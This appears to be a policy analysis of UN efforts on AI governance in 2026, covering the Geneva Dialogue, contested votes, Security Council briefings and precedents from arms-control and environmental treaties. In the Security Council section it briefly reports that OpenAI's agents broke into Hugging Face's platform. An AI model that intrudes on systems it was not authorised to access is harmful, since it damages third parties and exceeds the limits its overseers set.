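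The four areas of convergence roughly follow the four clusters. The fourth corresponds to the session on safety but keeps only the half about compatible approaches. At the end of that session, Bogantes and Finlay both listed independent testing and incident reporting among the main points, but the areas of convergence include neither. Both chairs had already left Bangladesh's call for binding obligations out of their closing remarks. The summary feeds into the 2027 consultations on common understandings, so a government that wants frontier testing among them will probably have to propose it again itself.

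Protecting children is the only specific safeguard in the four areas. Guterres had proposed a pledge on it, and Tammsaar thought that governments could set aside their political differences on this issue. If any binding rule came directly from the Geneva meeting, it would more likely concern chatbots and children than the training of frontier models. Such a rule would be worth having, and governments would learn something about enforcing a common rule on AI companies, but it would not slow the development of more capable systems.

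### How participants and observers judged it

Civil society groups liked the meeting better than its results. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*, several coalitions called the Dialogue a welcome beginning, commended the Co-Chairs and asked them to put red lines in the summary. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue on AI* lists the prohibitions they wanted: biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that uses lethal force, and AI that increases chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last is the most relevant to frontier AI. The ban on lethal force conflicts with the military exclusion, at least as it applies to armies. None of these prohibitions appears in the four areas of convergence.

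Aneja and Gupta of Digital Futures Lab saw a rare chance to revive global cooperation, and credited the organisers with asking participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add. Their main criticism is that the problem isn't a lack of places to talk, since researchers and affected communities have documented many of the harms for years. They want mandatory disclosures from frontier companies and enforceable red lines, but acknowledge that the UN has no enforcement authority. More practically, they suggest that the Dialogue give national regulators tools such as disclosure requirements and standards for government purchasing, which governments could use right away under their own laws. They also describe the United States as absent or peripheral, though "peripheral" is fairer because Strickland did speak.

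Unlike many developing-country governments, Aneja and Gupta question the assumption that more access to AI is good in itself. Ministers from Africa and Asia spent much of their time asking for more access. The South Centre (2026), a research body that developing countries set up, sided with the ministers and called for financing, measurable progress and capacity-building in its statement to the meeting. Business groups wanted something similar, and AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) stressed infrastructure, skills and supportive policy. Companies that want customers and governments that want computing power are natural allies in this forum, and neither has much reason to bring up limits.

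There is a good case that the meeting gave developing countries a voice. At a private discussion co-hosted by Brookings on 23 July, more than one participant called the Dialogue the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance. López also described member states as eager to finally have a say. Some people still had difficulty attending. Geetha Raju wrote the Indian centre's statement on incident reporting, but a colleague had to deliver it because Raju could not get a visa in time. The civil society coalitions asked for help with visas and for at least two weeks' notice of speaking slots.

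Others at the Brookings discussion found the Geneva talks abstract and the way forward unclear. One suggested that the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions rather than create new frameworks. The Geneva meeting fits that description well. Under such an arrangement, testing institutes and standards bodies could do much of the technical work behind a limit, but none of them can require a state to adopt one.

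## How much authority over AI will governments grant the UN?

Most governments are willing to let the UN study AI and host talks about it. Very few have proposed giving the UN power to regulate AI, and the United States, where most of the leading developers have their headquarters, objects even to the study and the talks. Three decisions by member states show roughly where governments stand, and speeches by leaders and ambassadors in New York in September 2026 help explain why.

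### Three decisions on the two bodies

| Decision | Date | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating the Panel and the Dialogue (the 2025 resolution) | 26 August 2025 | No vote | No vote | No vote |
| Appointing the Panel's forty members | 12 February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian-led draft on supporting the Panel and the Dialogue, in the Second Committee | 24 November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 42 or 47 |

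States decided something different each time, so these figures do not show that support for the two bodies collapsed within fifteen months. States created the bodies in 2025, approved a list of names for the Panel in February, and voted in November on a new text by Russia and four partners. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against the Panel in February. Both also voted against the Russian draft, along with 55 states that had not voted against the Panel.

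The February vote was held because the American delegation requested it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. According to the United Nations press release, Ukraine's delegate supported the Panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. At least one of the two abstentions was therefore not about how much authority the UN should have. Another 72 member states did not vote.

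The Second Committee handles economic and development questions, and all 193 member states sit on it. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, its sponsors oppose the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and want broader access for developing nations. The draft also affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI. Although it was the most divisive of the three decisions, press reports describe it as covering what the UN should discuss and promote, with nothing that would let the UN regulate a company or a state.

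Reports of the November vote disagree on the number of abstentions and the date. Russian outlets give 42 abstentions, while EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47. The higher figure may be a mistake, because EconoTimes gives the same number for a trade text that the committee approved at the same time. But it would bring the number of states taking part to 183, in line with the 183 and 184 in two of the committee's other votes. Abstentions do not count as votes cast, so the difference does not affect the result. EconoTimes dates the vote to 25 November, but Sputnik had published the result by 11:49 p.m. on the 24th, New York time, so the Russian mission's date of 24 November, quoted by 72news.ru, must be right.

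The 79 supporters were 58% of those voting yes or no but fewer than half of those taking part, although Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, claimed afterwards that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments. Their majority was enough for a resolution, but they would have needed 91 votes to adopt a treaty text under the default two-thirds rule.

The committee has approved the draft, but the General Assembly's plenary is still due to consider it in December 2026. The same states vote in both, so a very different result would be surprising.

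### Why the European Union opposed a text supporting the Panel

In February, Cyprus had welcomed the Panel on behalf of the European Union and fifteen other countries, and called on its forty members to uphold the Panel's scientific excellence and independence. At least four of those fifteen countries (Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland) sided with the EU against the Russian draft in November.

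The EU's stated objection was about timing and procedure. Ireland's delegate, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. That process is presumably the review of the Global Digital Compact, which the 2025 resolution names as the occasion for deciding the two bodies' future. Canada's delegate, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called their objections mainly procedural. The British delegate said the vote itself proved there was no consensus.

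The wording matters because negotiators often begin a new text by copying what the Assembly has already adopted, so language on monopolies and technology sharing would have a head start in the review. A text that passes by 79 votes to 57 also lacks the broad agreement that the EU valued when governments created the two bodies. When the 2025 resolution passed without a vote, Denmark's delegate said for the bloc that the outcome "sends a strong signal to the world" that the UN remained relevant, according to the United Nations.

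Chumakov dismissed the objections as pretexts and said Western resistance was strongest on technology sharing and development assistance. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but objections described as "mainly procedural" could also have had other grounds, and the US delegate objected to the substance, saying that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. The choice of sponsors can't have helped either, since many European governments would hesitate to join Russia, Belarus and North Korea on almost any text.

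Another reason not to read too much into the vote is that American opposition in that committee is partly habitual. The committee approved thirteen texts and took recorded votes on twelve of them. The United States opposed one on trade and could not support another on sand and dust storms because it referred to meetings in Tehran.

### What the companies asked the Security Council for

By the autumn, heads of government were discussing AI. The Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University, reports in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI. Only five delegations had mentioned it four years earlier. On 23 September France, which held the presidency of the Security Council that month, convened a meeting on AI and international security. The Council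 had discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, but the Center describes this as the Council's first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable systems.

Four people briefed the Council: Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents had broken into that summer. Companies rarely ask for international rules on their own products, and the details of such requests matter because a call for regulation can mean many different things.

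Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can align and monitor them and keep them safe. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists his requests:

- common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do and for assessing their risks
- fast and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents
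- secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts can share news of vulnerabilities

He wanted accountable governments to set the standards through democratic processes. None of these requests is a limit by itself. A standard for measuring capability becomes a limit only when somebody attaches a consequence to the measurement, such as a ban on releasing models that exceed a certain level.

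Amodei went further and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to evaluate frontier systems, and he wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) also lists a mechanism for reporting serious incidents across borders. The bioweapons ban would be hard to police, like the ban on designing pathogens described earlier, but it is a good choice for a first agreement because no government would want to oppose it publicly.

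According to these accounts, neither executive asked for a cap on training computation, which would be the most direct restraint on their own businesses, but both said their companies were willing to slow down. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had already done so on its own for safety reasons, and Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. A company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. A common rule would remove most of that disadvantage, so the executives have a commercial reason to want one as well as a public one. This doesn't make the request insincere, but it suggests that they would prefer rules that restrict their competitors at least as much as themselves.

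Bengio asked for a shared definition of AI incidents and for international agreements on making AI safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI. Developers would then need permission before going ahead, a requirement similar to mandatory testing before release and possibly stricter. The rule against prescribing policy covers the Panel's reports, not a Co-Chair speaking for himself. But governments that already distrust the Panel are unlikely to separate the Co-Chair's opinions from the Panel's findings, so the speech may have lost the Panel some of the protection that its careful July report had earned.

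Delangue was the least interested in restraint. He argued that the greatest danger is unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, and strong states and weaker ones. His company, Hugging Face, had used a Chinese model to help repel OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hugging Face's business depends on sharing models, so he has a commercial interest in keeping them open. The example still poses a problem for anyone drafting a limit, because it shows that safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders.

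RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that the meeting ended without an international agreement or a common limit on the pace of development. France wanted, in part, to establish that AI belongs on the Security Council's agenda. French diplomats argued that AI makes dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*, an unnamed European diplomat gave another reason, that interacting algorithms might one day trigger a war. The Council could also examine military uses of AI, which are excluded from the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue. But the United States was opposed, and it can veto any binding decision.

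### The American refusal

Donald Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that AI's rapid advance was no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices that help countries build their own capacity, but said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

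That last remark is bad news for anyone who sees the Dialogue as groundwork for a treaty, because Kratsios announced in advance that his government would resist letting the talks lead to anything further.

The American delegation had given its fullest reasons in February, when Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, called the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and argued that AI will determine economic and strategic competition in this century. She also refused to cede authority to international bodies that "may be influenced by authoritarian regimes", and complained that the Panel's members had not been chosen transparently, as AP reported.

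The argument about mandate is the weakest of these. Lovelace put peace and security first among the UN's proper tasks, but when France brought AI to the Security Council on that ground seven months later, Kratsios still objected. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Guterres replied that two UN agencies and his digital technology office had reviewed the candidates independently, but governments then voted on the forty names as a single list. Britain welcomed the Panel but had a milder version of the same worry, and urged the members to publish how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

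The fear of authoritarian influence is a much stronger objection to a UN regulator than to the Panel, which has two Chinese members out of forty and can't instruct anybody. States that censor their own citizens could use a regulator with power over AI models to demand that developers everywhere suppress political speech, so its designers would need to restrict it to a few physical dangers, such as pathogens.

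Kratsios also argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand". That is true, and it is a reason to support the Panel, whose only job is to help governments understand AI. If a lack of understanding were the real obstacle, the United States would have little reason to oppose forty experts who summarise research.

Competition is probably the main reason. Trump told the Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and everyone else and would stay there, and that he would not stifle something "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", though he also said the Justice Department would watch AI closely. A country that believes it is ahead has the most to lose from a common limit, at least until it becomes convinced that the technology endangers its own people.

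The US refusal applies more to UN authority than to cooperation. Lovelace promised support for "like-minded nations" working together, and Washington agreed with Beijing in September on a narrow channel for AI incidents. The position is also fairly new. In 2024 the United States backed China's Assembly resolution on capacity-building, and the US Secretary of State chaired a Security Council meeting on AI. A later president might return to that policy. The next one takes office in January 2029, about three weeks before the first Panel members' terms end, so the Panel's membership and powers could come up again under a different American government.

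### The other permanent members of the Council

The remaining four states with a veto all accept some role for the UN, but they mean very different things by it.

France asked for the most UN authority over AI. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) reports that its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN framework, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. He argued that capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Applying this principle would mean slowing development whenever evaluation falls behind, which would in effect limit frontier AI. Barrot also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age. The comparison is imperfect, because governments ran the early nuclear programmes while private companies build most frontier AI, but it shows that he wanted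 more than an exchange of views.

Britain agreed about the danger but looked outside the UN for common rules on frontier AI. Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the Council that governments could not ignore the companies' warnings, "because they are right". He wants a single set of global standards for safe development and plans to pursue it through the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027.

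Fu Cong, China's ambassador, asked for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for governments to give "equal importance to development and security". He also accused certain large powers of trying to preserve their superiority through monopoly and digital hegemony, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). When the Assembly adopted the Chinese resolution in 2024, Fu had already called the UN the most representative and inclusive forum for governing AI and criticised planned American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*.

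These two arguments fit together. A forum where developing countries hold most of the votes is a good place to object to American controls on technology, and China usually has more friends there than the United States does. That doesn't make its concern about safety false, since Chinese officials have been warning the Council about uncontrolled AI since 2023. But CNews describes China as calling for restrictions, and the words that other outlets quote are milder. Better frameworks and more cooperation would not oblige China to open a single data centre to inspectors. In February its delegate had asked the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", which is no more specific about limits. (China has also proposed an AI organisation of its own.)

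Russia wants the UN to be central to the discussion of AI but to have no say over the controls. Its deputy ambassador told the Council that reducing the risks begins with human control over AI, that each state should decide on its own controls, and that dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Leaving the controls to each state would rule out an international regulator. Two months later, Russia pushed its draft to a vote against the objections of 57 states, which is hard to reconcile with its demand for consensus. The Russian ambassador has also said that he sees no reason for additional restrictions on military AI, according to 72news.ru.

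### Developing countries and the price of taking part

The Group of 77 and China regretted the vote on the Panel. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the group in February, repeated its call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. Such frameworks could include binding rules, but the benefits she named were better public services, wider access to education and health, and faster progress towards the UN's development goals.

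These governments want more than access to AI. The Co-Chairs' summary of the Geneva meeting, as CADE describes it, also mentions the capacity to develop, shape and govern the technology. Cuba's delegate argued similarly in November that developing countries need a meaningful role in creating AI and in setting its rules. A government that hopes to have its own AI developers one day will view a cap on training computation differently from one that expects only to buy the product.

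The group did not vote as a bloc on the Russian draft. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar among those in favour. Paraguay voted against. Only 79 states supported the draft, so more than fifty of the group's 134 members did not, even though it addressed their own priorities.

In explaining its vote, Mexico supported the text but asked everyone to respect the Assembly's existing mandates for the Panel and the Dialogue, which suggests it did not want the new text to change them. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for developing and least developed countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. Paying for their travel would cost little compared with almost anything else governments have asked for. Zambia's complaint is practical, and probably a better guide to what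 small delegations need than most of the speeches about sovereignty. If a government can't afford to send people to a two-day meeting in New York, it will struggle to follow the years of technical talks that a treaty on frontier AI would require.

### Do supporters of the UN want limits or access?

On the public evidence, governments mostly want access to AI. The states that supported the November draft endorsed wider access and opposed monopoly. China's delegates speak of both safety and development but are more specific about development. France is the clearest exception among the large powers, and Bangladesh asked for binding obligations in Geneva. The governments with the most votes in the Assembly therefore tend to want technology and a say in the rules. France and Britain speak most openly about restraining frontier AI, but they have few votes and only a small part of the industry.

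The draft's attack on monopoly could still lead some of its supporters towards limits, depending on the limit. A high cap on training computation would restrain only the leaders, at least at first, and give everyone else time to catch up, which might appeal to governments that resent American dominance. India or Brazil would find a cap much less attractive if it were low enough to stop their own developers from reaching a level that American companies had already passed. Licensing would require tests and lawyers, which large companies can afford more easily than new ones. It could therefore strengthen the monopoly these governments oppose, unless somebody pays for poorer countries' developers to go through the process.

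Access and limits conflict most directly over open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Developing countries benefit from these models, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous after its release. Rules that blocked the release of only the most dangerous models would preserve nearly all of that benefit. But governments would need to trust whoever decided which models were too dangerous, and after the September speeches it is hard to name a body that Washington, Beijing and the Group of 77 would all accept in that role.

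In principle, governments that want access to AI could accept limits in return for computing power, training and a part in writing the rules. France and Britain can't offer much of this alone because the chips and the leading models come largely from American companies. The United States could, and Kratsios told the Council that he wanted "allies and partners" to share in the technology's benefits. But he was offering American AI to countries that cooperate with the United States, with no common limit on how the technology develops.

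## How have UN science bodies and forums led to binding treaties before?

Scientific bodies and open talks preceded several binding treaties, and governments clearly drew on them for the ozone and climate treaties. But the treaties that restrained a technology also had the consent of most of the states that held it, and those states could usually manage without what they gave up. UN talks on autonomous weapons have gone on for twelve years without that consent and have not produced a treaty.

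| Case | First scientific body, forum or mandate | Treaty text agreed | Years between | Position of the states that held the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | UN committee on the ozone layer, 1977 | Vienna Convention, 1985, and Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 8 and 10 | Joined both |
| Climate | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, 1988 | Framework Convention, 1992, and Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 4 and 9 | Joined the first, but the United States never ratified the second |
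| Nuclear testing | UN radiation committee, 1955 | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 8 | Three powers wrote it, while France and China stayed out |
| Non-proliferation | Assembly resolution asking for a treaty, 1961 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 7 | The two superpowers drafted it, and France and China joined in 1992 |
| Nuclear prohibition | Conference on the effects of nuclear weapons, 2013 | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 4 | None joined |
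| Cybercrime | Assembly negotiating mandate, 2019 | Convention against Cybercrime, 2024 | 5 | The United States has not signed |
| Autonomous weapons | UN expert meetings, 2014 | None | 12 so far | The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules |

Choosing the starting dates takes some judgement. Chemists published the case against ozone-destroying gases in 1974, three years before the UN formed a committee on them. But every gap is at least four years, and both treaties with four-year gaps lacked something essential, since the climate convention had no binding cap on emissions and no nuclear-armed state was party to the nuclear prohibition.

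### Ozone: a small group writes the limit, and everyone joins

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The UN Environment Programme set up a committee in 1977 to pool the evidence and opened treaty talks among a few dozen governments in 1982. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 had only 28 signatories and committed them to research and to sharing data.

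The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 set the limits, obliging its parties to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs and then halve it by the end of the century. Twenty-four states and the European Community signed on the first day, including the United States, Japan and the large European producers. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, but nobody had yet proved what caused it, and research aircraft were still collecting the decisive measurements while the diplomats met in Montreal. Governments therefore relied on models and a shared assessment when they accepted costly cuts. That is encouraging for anyone who worries that clear evidence about AI will arrive too late.

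Industry made this easier. DuPont, an American company that produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. It also faced the prospect of American rules that its foreign competitors would escape, so a global limit suited it better.

The negotiators drafted the protocol to attract countries beyond the first 24. It could enter into force only after at least eleven ratifications covering two thirds of world consumption, so small consumers couldn't have started it alone. Parties had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries an economic reason to join. Developing countries with low consumption could delay the cuts by ten years, and in 1990 governments agreed on a fund to help pay for the switch. By 2009 every UN member state had joined.

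The scientists probably contributed most after the treaty existed. Expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the parties can tighten the cuts on a listed gas by a qualified majority vote. The decision binds even the states that voted against it, without fresh ratification. This is one way to keep a fixed limit from going out of date, a problem any cap on training computation would have. Governments accepted this procedure for a short list of chemicals, but they would give up much more by letting a majority revise a cap on AI.

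### Climate: fast science, a fast treaty and no cap

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the closest precedent for what people hope the AI Panel will become. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988. That December, the General Assembly endorsed it and asked for recommendations, including elements for a possible climate convention. The AI Panel has no such task, since its reports must not prescribe policy.

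The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990. Its scientists were certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but did not expect to detect this unequivocally in observations for a decade or more. The UN General Assembly nevertheless set up a negotiating committee that December, open to every member state. The committee first met in February 1991 and adopted the Framework Convention on Climate Change on 9 May 1992. A forum open to all states can therefore work quickly, at least on a treaty that imposes few obligations.

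The European Community pressed for the convention to include a commitment to hold emissions at their 1990 level by 2000. The United States refused, so the convention set an "aim" instead of a binding target, and the United States ratified it within months. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 introduced binding caps, but only for industrialised countries, which left out China and India. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, Canada later withdrew, and world emissions kept rising.

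The IPCC did help by making its findings harder for governments to dispute, which the AI Panel can't easily copy. Governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers, as Oweke describes. A minister will find it awkward to dispute a sentence in a negotiation a year after their own delegation approved it. But this process is slow and exposed to politics, since assessments now take six to seven years and approval has become harder. Richer countries strongly opposed any such link between governments and the AI Panel, so the Panel can publish every year, but no government has to endorse what it publishes.

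Climate change is the best precedent for the sequence of a scientific body, a General Assembly mandate and then a treaty, but it is weak support for the claim that limits follow.

### Nuclear tests: agree on what others can detect

In December 1955 the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Fallout from an American test at Bikini Atoll had sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat the year before, and governments wanted to know how the tests were affecting everyone else. Fifteen states, including the three that then had nuclear weapons, sent scientists. In their first report, in 1958, the scientists concluded that fallout exposed the whole world's population to radiation and that ending it would benefit human health. The committee did not adopt a Soviet proposal to call for an immediate halt to testing, so it stopped just short of prescribing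 a policy.

The committee gave opponents of testing a respectable source, but a different group of scientists helped the diplomats more. Experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to work out how one country could detect another's explosions. Tests in the atmosphere release radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far from the site, but small underground tests can look like earthquakes on a seismograph. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it wanted at least seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three.

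In Moscow in July 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom took less than two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They avoided the problem of underground tests by leaving them out of the ban. They signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August and opened it to all other states three days later, and it came into force in October. More than a hundred states signed within months. France and China did not sign, and continued testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

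The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did very little to slow weapons development, because the parties moved their tests underground. A cap on training computation could similarly do little to slow AI development if it covered only the large data centres that outsiders can see, because developers could move training elsewhere.

In the 1990s, governments negotiated a ban on all nuclear tests at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The Conference works by consensus, so India was able to block the text. Australia then took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty could enter into force only after 44 named states with nuclear technology had ratified it. Several of them, including the United States and China, never have, so the treaty is not in force despite the Assembly's vote.

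### Non-proliferation: access in exchange for restraint

Many developing countries seem to want a bargain on AI in which they accept limits and receive technology, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the clearest example of such a bargain. Ireland had campaigned for a non-proliferation treaty, and the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the idea in 1961. The talks took place in a committee of eighteen states in Geneva, though France stayed away. The United States and the Soviet Union put forward identical drafts there in August 1967. Both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and the Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany.

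The other states could not rewrite that central rule, but in return for accepting it, the treaty promises them access to civilian nuclear technology and obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The two superpowers made some last changes in response to debate in the Assembly, which then commended the text on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty came into force in 1970, once the three powers that hold its official copies (the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom) and forty other states had ratified it.

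Verification was also more developed than it is for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957, so the drafters could assign inspections to it. Nuclear material is physical, rare and hard to make, and inspectors can weigh it.

The bargain has done more to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than to eliminate existing arsenals. Only a handful of countries outside the original five have built nuclear weapons, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The five recognised nuclear powers still have their arsenals, and the treaty's review conference in May 2026 failed to reach consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. Governments considering a similar deal on AI know this history, so they are likely to ask for the chips and the training up front.

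### Nuclear prohibition: a majority acts alone

By the 2010s many governments had given up waiting for nuclear disarmament. The shared science came from three conferences that Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear explosions do to people, food supplies and the climate. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, while the Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

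All nine nuclear-armed states stayed out of the negotiations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and binds its parties, none of which had nuclear weapons to give up. Its supporters hope it will stigmatise the weapons over time, and it may, but no warheads have been dismantled because of it yet. Ordinary General Assembly resolutions haven't led to any being dismantled either, although the Assembly has approved a Japanese-led text on abolishing nuclear weapons for 33 years running, most recently in committee with 150 votes in favour.

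If 122 states adopted a treaty against frontier AI without the United States and China, it would be in much the same position as the nuclear ban. It could still stop its parties from hosting data centres for foreign developers, which would be a larger practical effect than the nuclear ban has in most countries without nuclear weapons. But little data-centre capacity is outside the United States and China.

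### Cybercrime: a divided vote that still led to a treaty

A divided vote in the General Assembly does not rule out a treaty. On 27 December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime, according to the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). Russia had written the resolution, and 47 states sponsored it, including China, India, Iran and North Korea, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Press release on the UN General Assembly vote* (2019). Gulf Today's *un gives green light to draft treat to combat cybercrime* (2019) reported that the United States and the European Union objected. Many Western governments already had their own treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, and feared that a new one would help governments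 police speech.

The vote on the 2019 resolution was very similar to the 79 to 57 vote by which a committee approved Russia's draft on AI in November 2026. Unlike that draft, the 2019 resolution ordered negotiations on a treaty.

The opponents chose to negotiate, but first they secured a voting rule that strengthened their position. In May 2021, when the Assembly was settling how the committee would take decisions, Brazil proposed requiring a two-thirds majority on matters of substance whenever consensus failed. The amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations, and the Assembly then adopted the whole text without a vote. The rule gave no single state a veto, but the 60 states that had voted no in 2019 could together block any text they could not accept, because they made up 43% of those voting yes or no. Russia and its partners therefore could not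 outvote them.

The UN cybercrime convention came out of negotiations, with no scientific panel to prepare it. Government experts had discussed cybercrime at the UN since 2011, but they did not agree that a new treaty was necessary. The General Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024, after what the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024) calls a five-year negotiation process.

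Many of the early opponents have since signed the convention. By late September 2026 it had 95 signatories, including the European Union, according to Verdragenbank's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, a list in the Dutch government's treaty database. Among them are 28 of the 60 states that voted against the project in 2019, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. The United States has not signed. Its State Department told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that it "continues to review the treaty". The US absence matters because American companies store much of the electronic evidence that police in other countries want.

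Signing a treaty is also easier than ratifying it. According to the UN Treaty Collection's *Convention des Nations Unies contre la cybercriminalité*, the convention needs forty ratifications to come into force. It had three, from Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam. All three rejected the clause that lets another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also declined to be bound by three of the articles on crimes, which cover online child sexual abuse and intimate images shared without consent. Reservations like these would seriously weaken a cap on AI, because the value of one country's restraint depends on everyone else's.

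The UN Cybercrime Convention may become a route to binding rules on AI before the Panel or the Dialogue does. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals for such a protocol, although governments still can't agree on the rules for meetings of the convention's parties. China wants to make it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI. Russia's draft covers the criminal use of AI alongside extremism and public disorder, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts. Britain wants proof of a real gap that neither the convention nor other international agreements fill, and the EU and Norway want any new offences to be narrow and specific to computers.

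None of these proposals would limit the training or release of frontier AI. China's proposed offence could be used against ordinary political argument, which supports part of the American fear about UN rules. The proposals also suggest that a ban on using AI to design pathogens, which would also be a matter for national criminal law, would fit the UN's existing practice fairly well. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention's neutral wording can already cover some crimes that involve AI.

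### Autonomous weapons: twelve years of talks

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Governments discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. These weapons are outside the remit of the Panel and the Dialogue, but the talks have moved from expert discussion towards an agreed text, which is the progression that supporters of the two bodies have in mind.

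Experts met informally on lethal autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and governments then set up a formal group. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reported that a conference in 2021 failed to open treaty negotiations because Russia, the United States and others opposed them. Two years later, the parties gave the group the more definite task of formulating "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding the nature of the instrument in advance, according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025).

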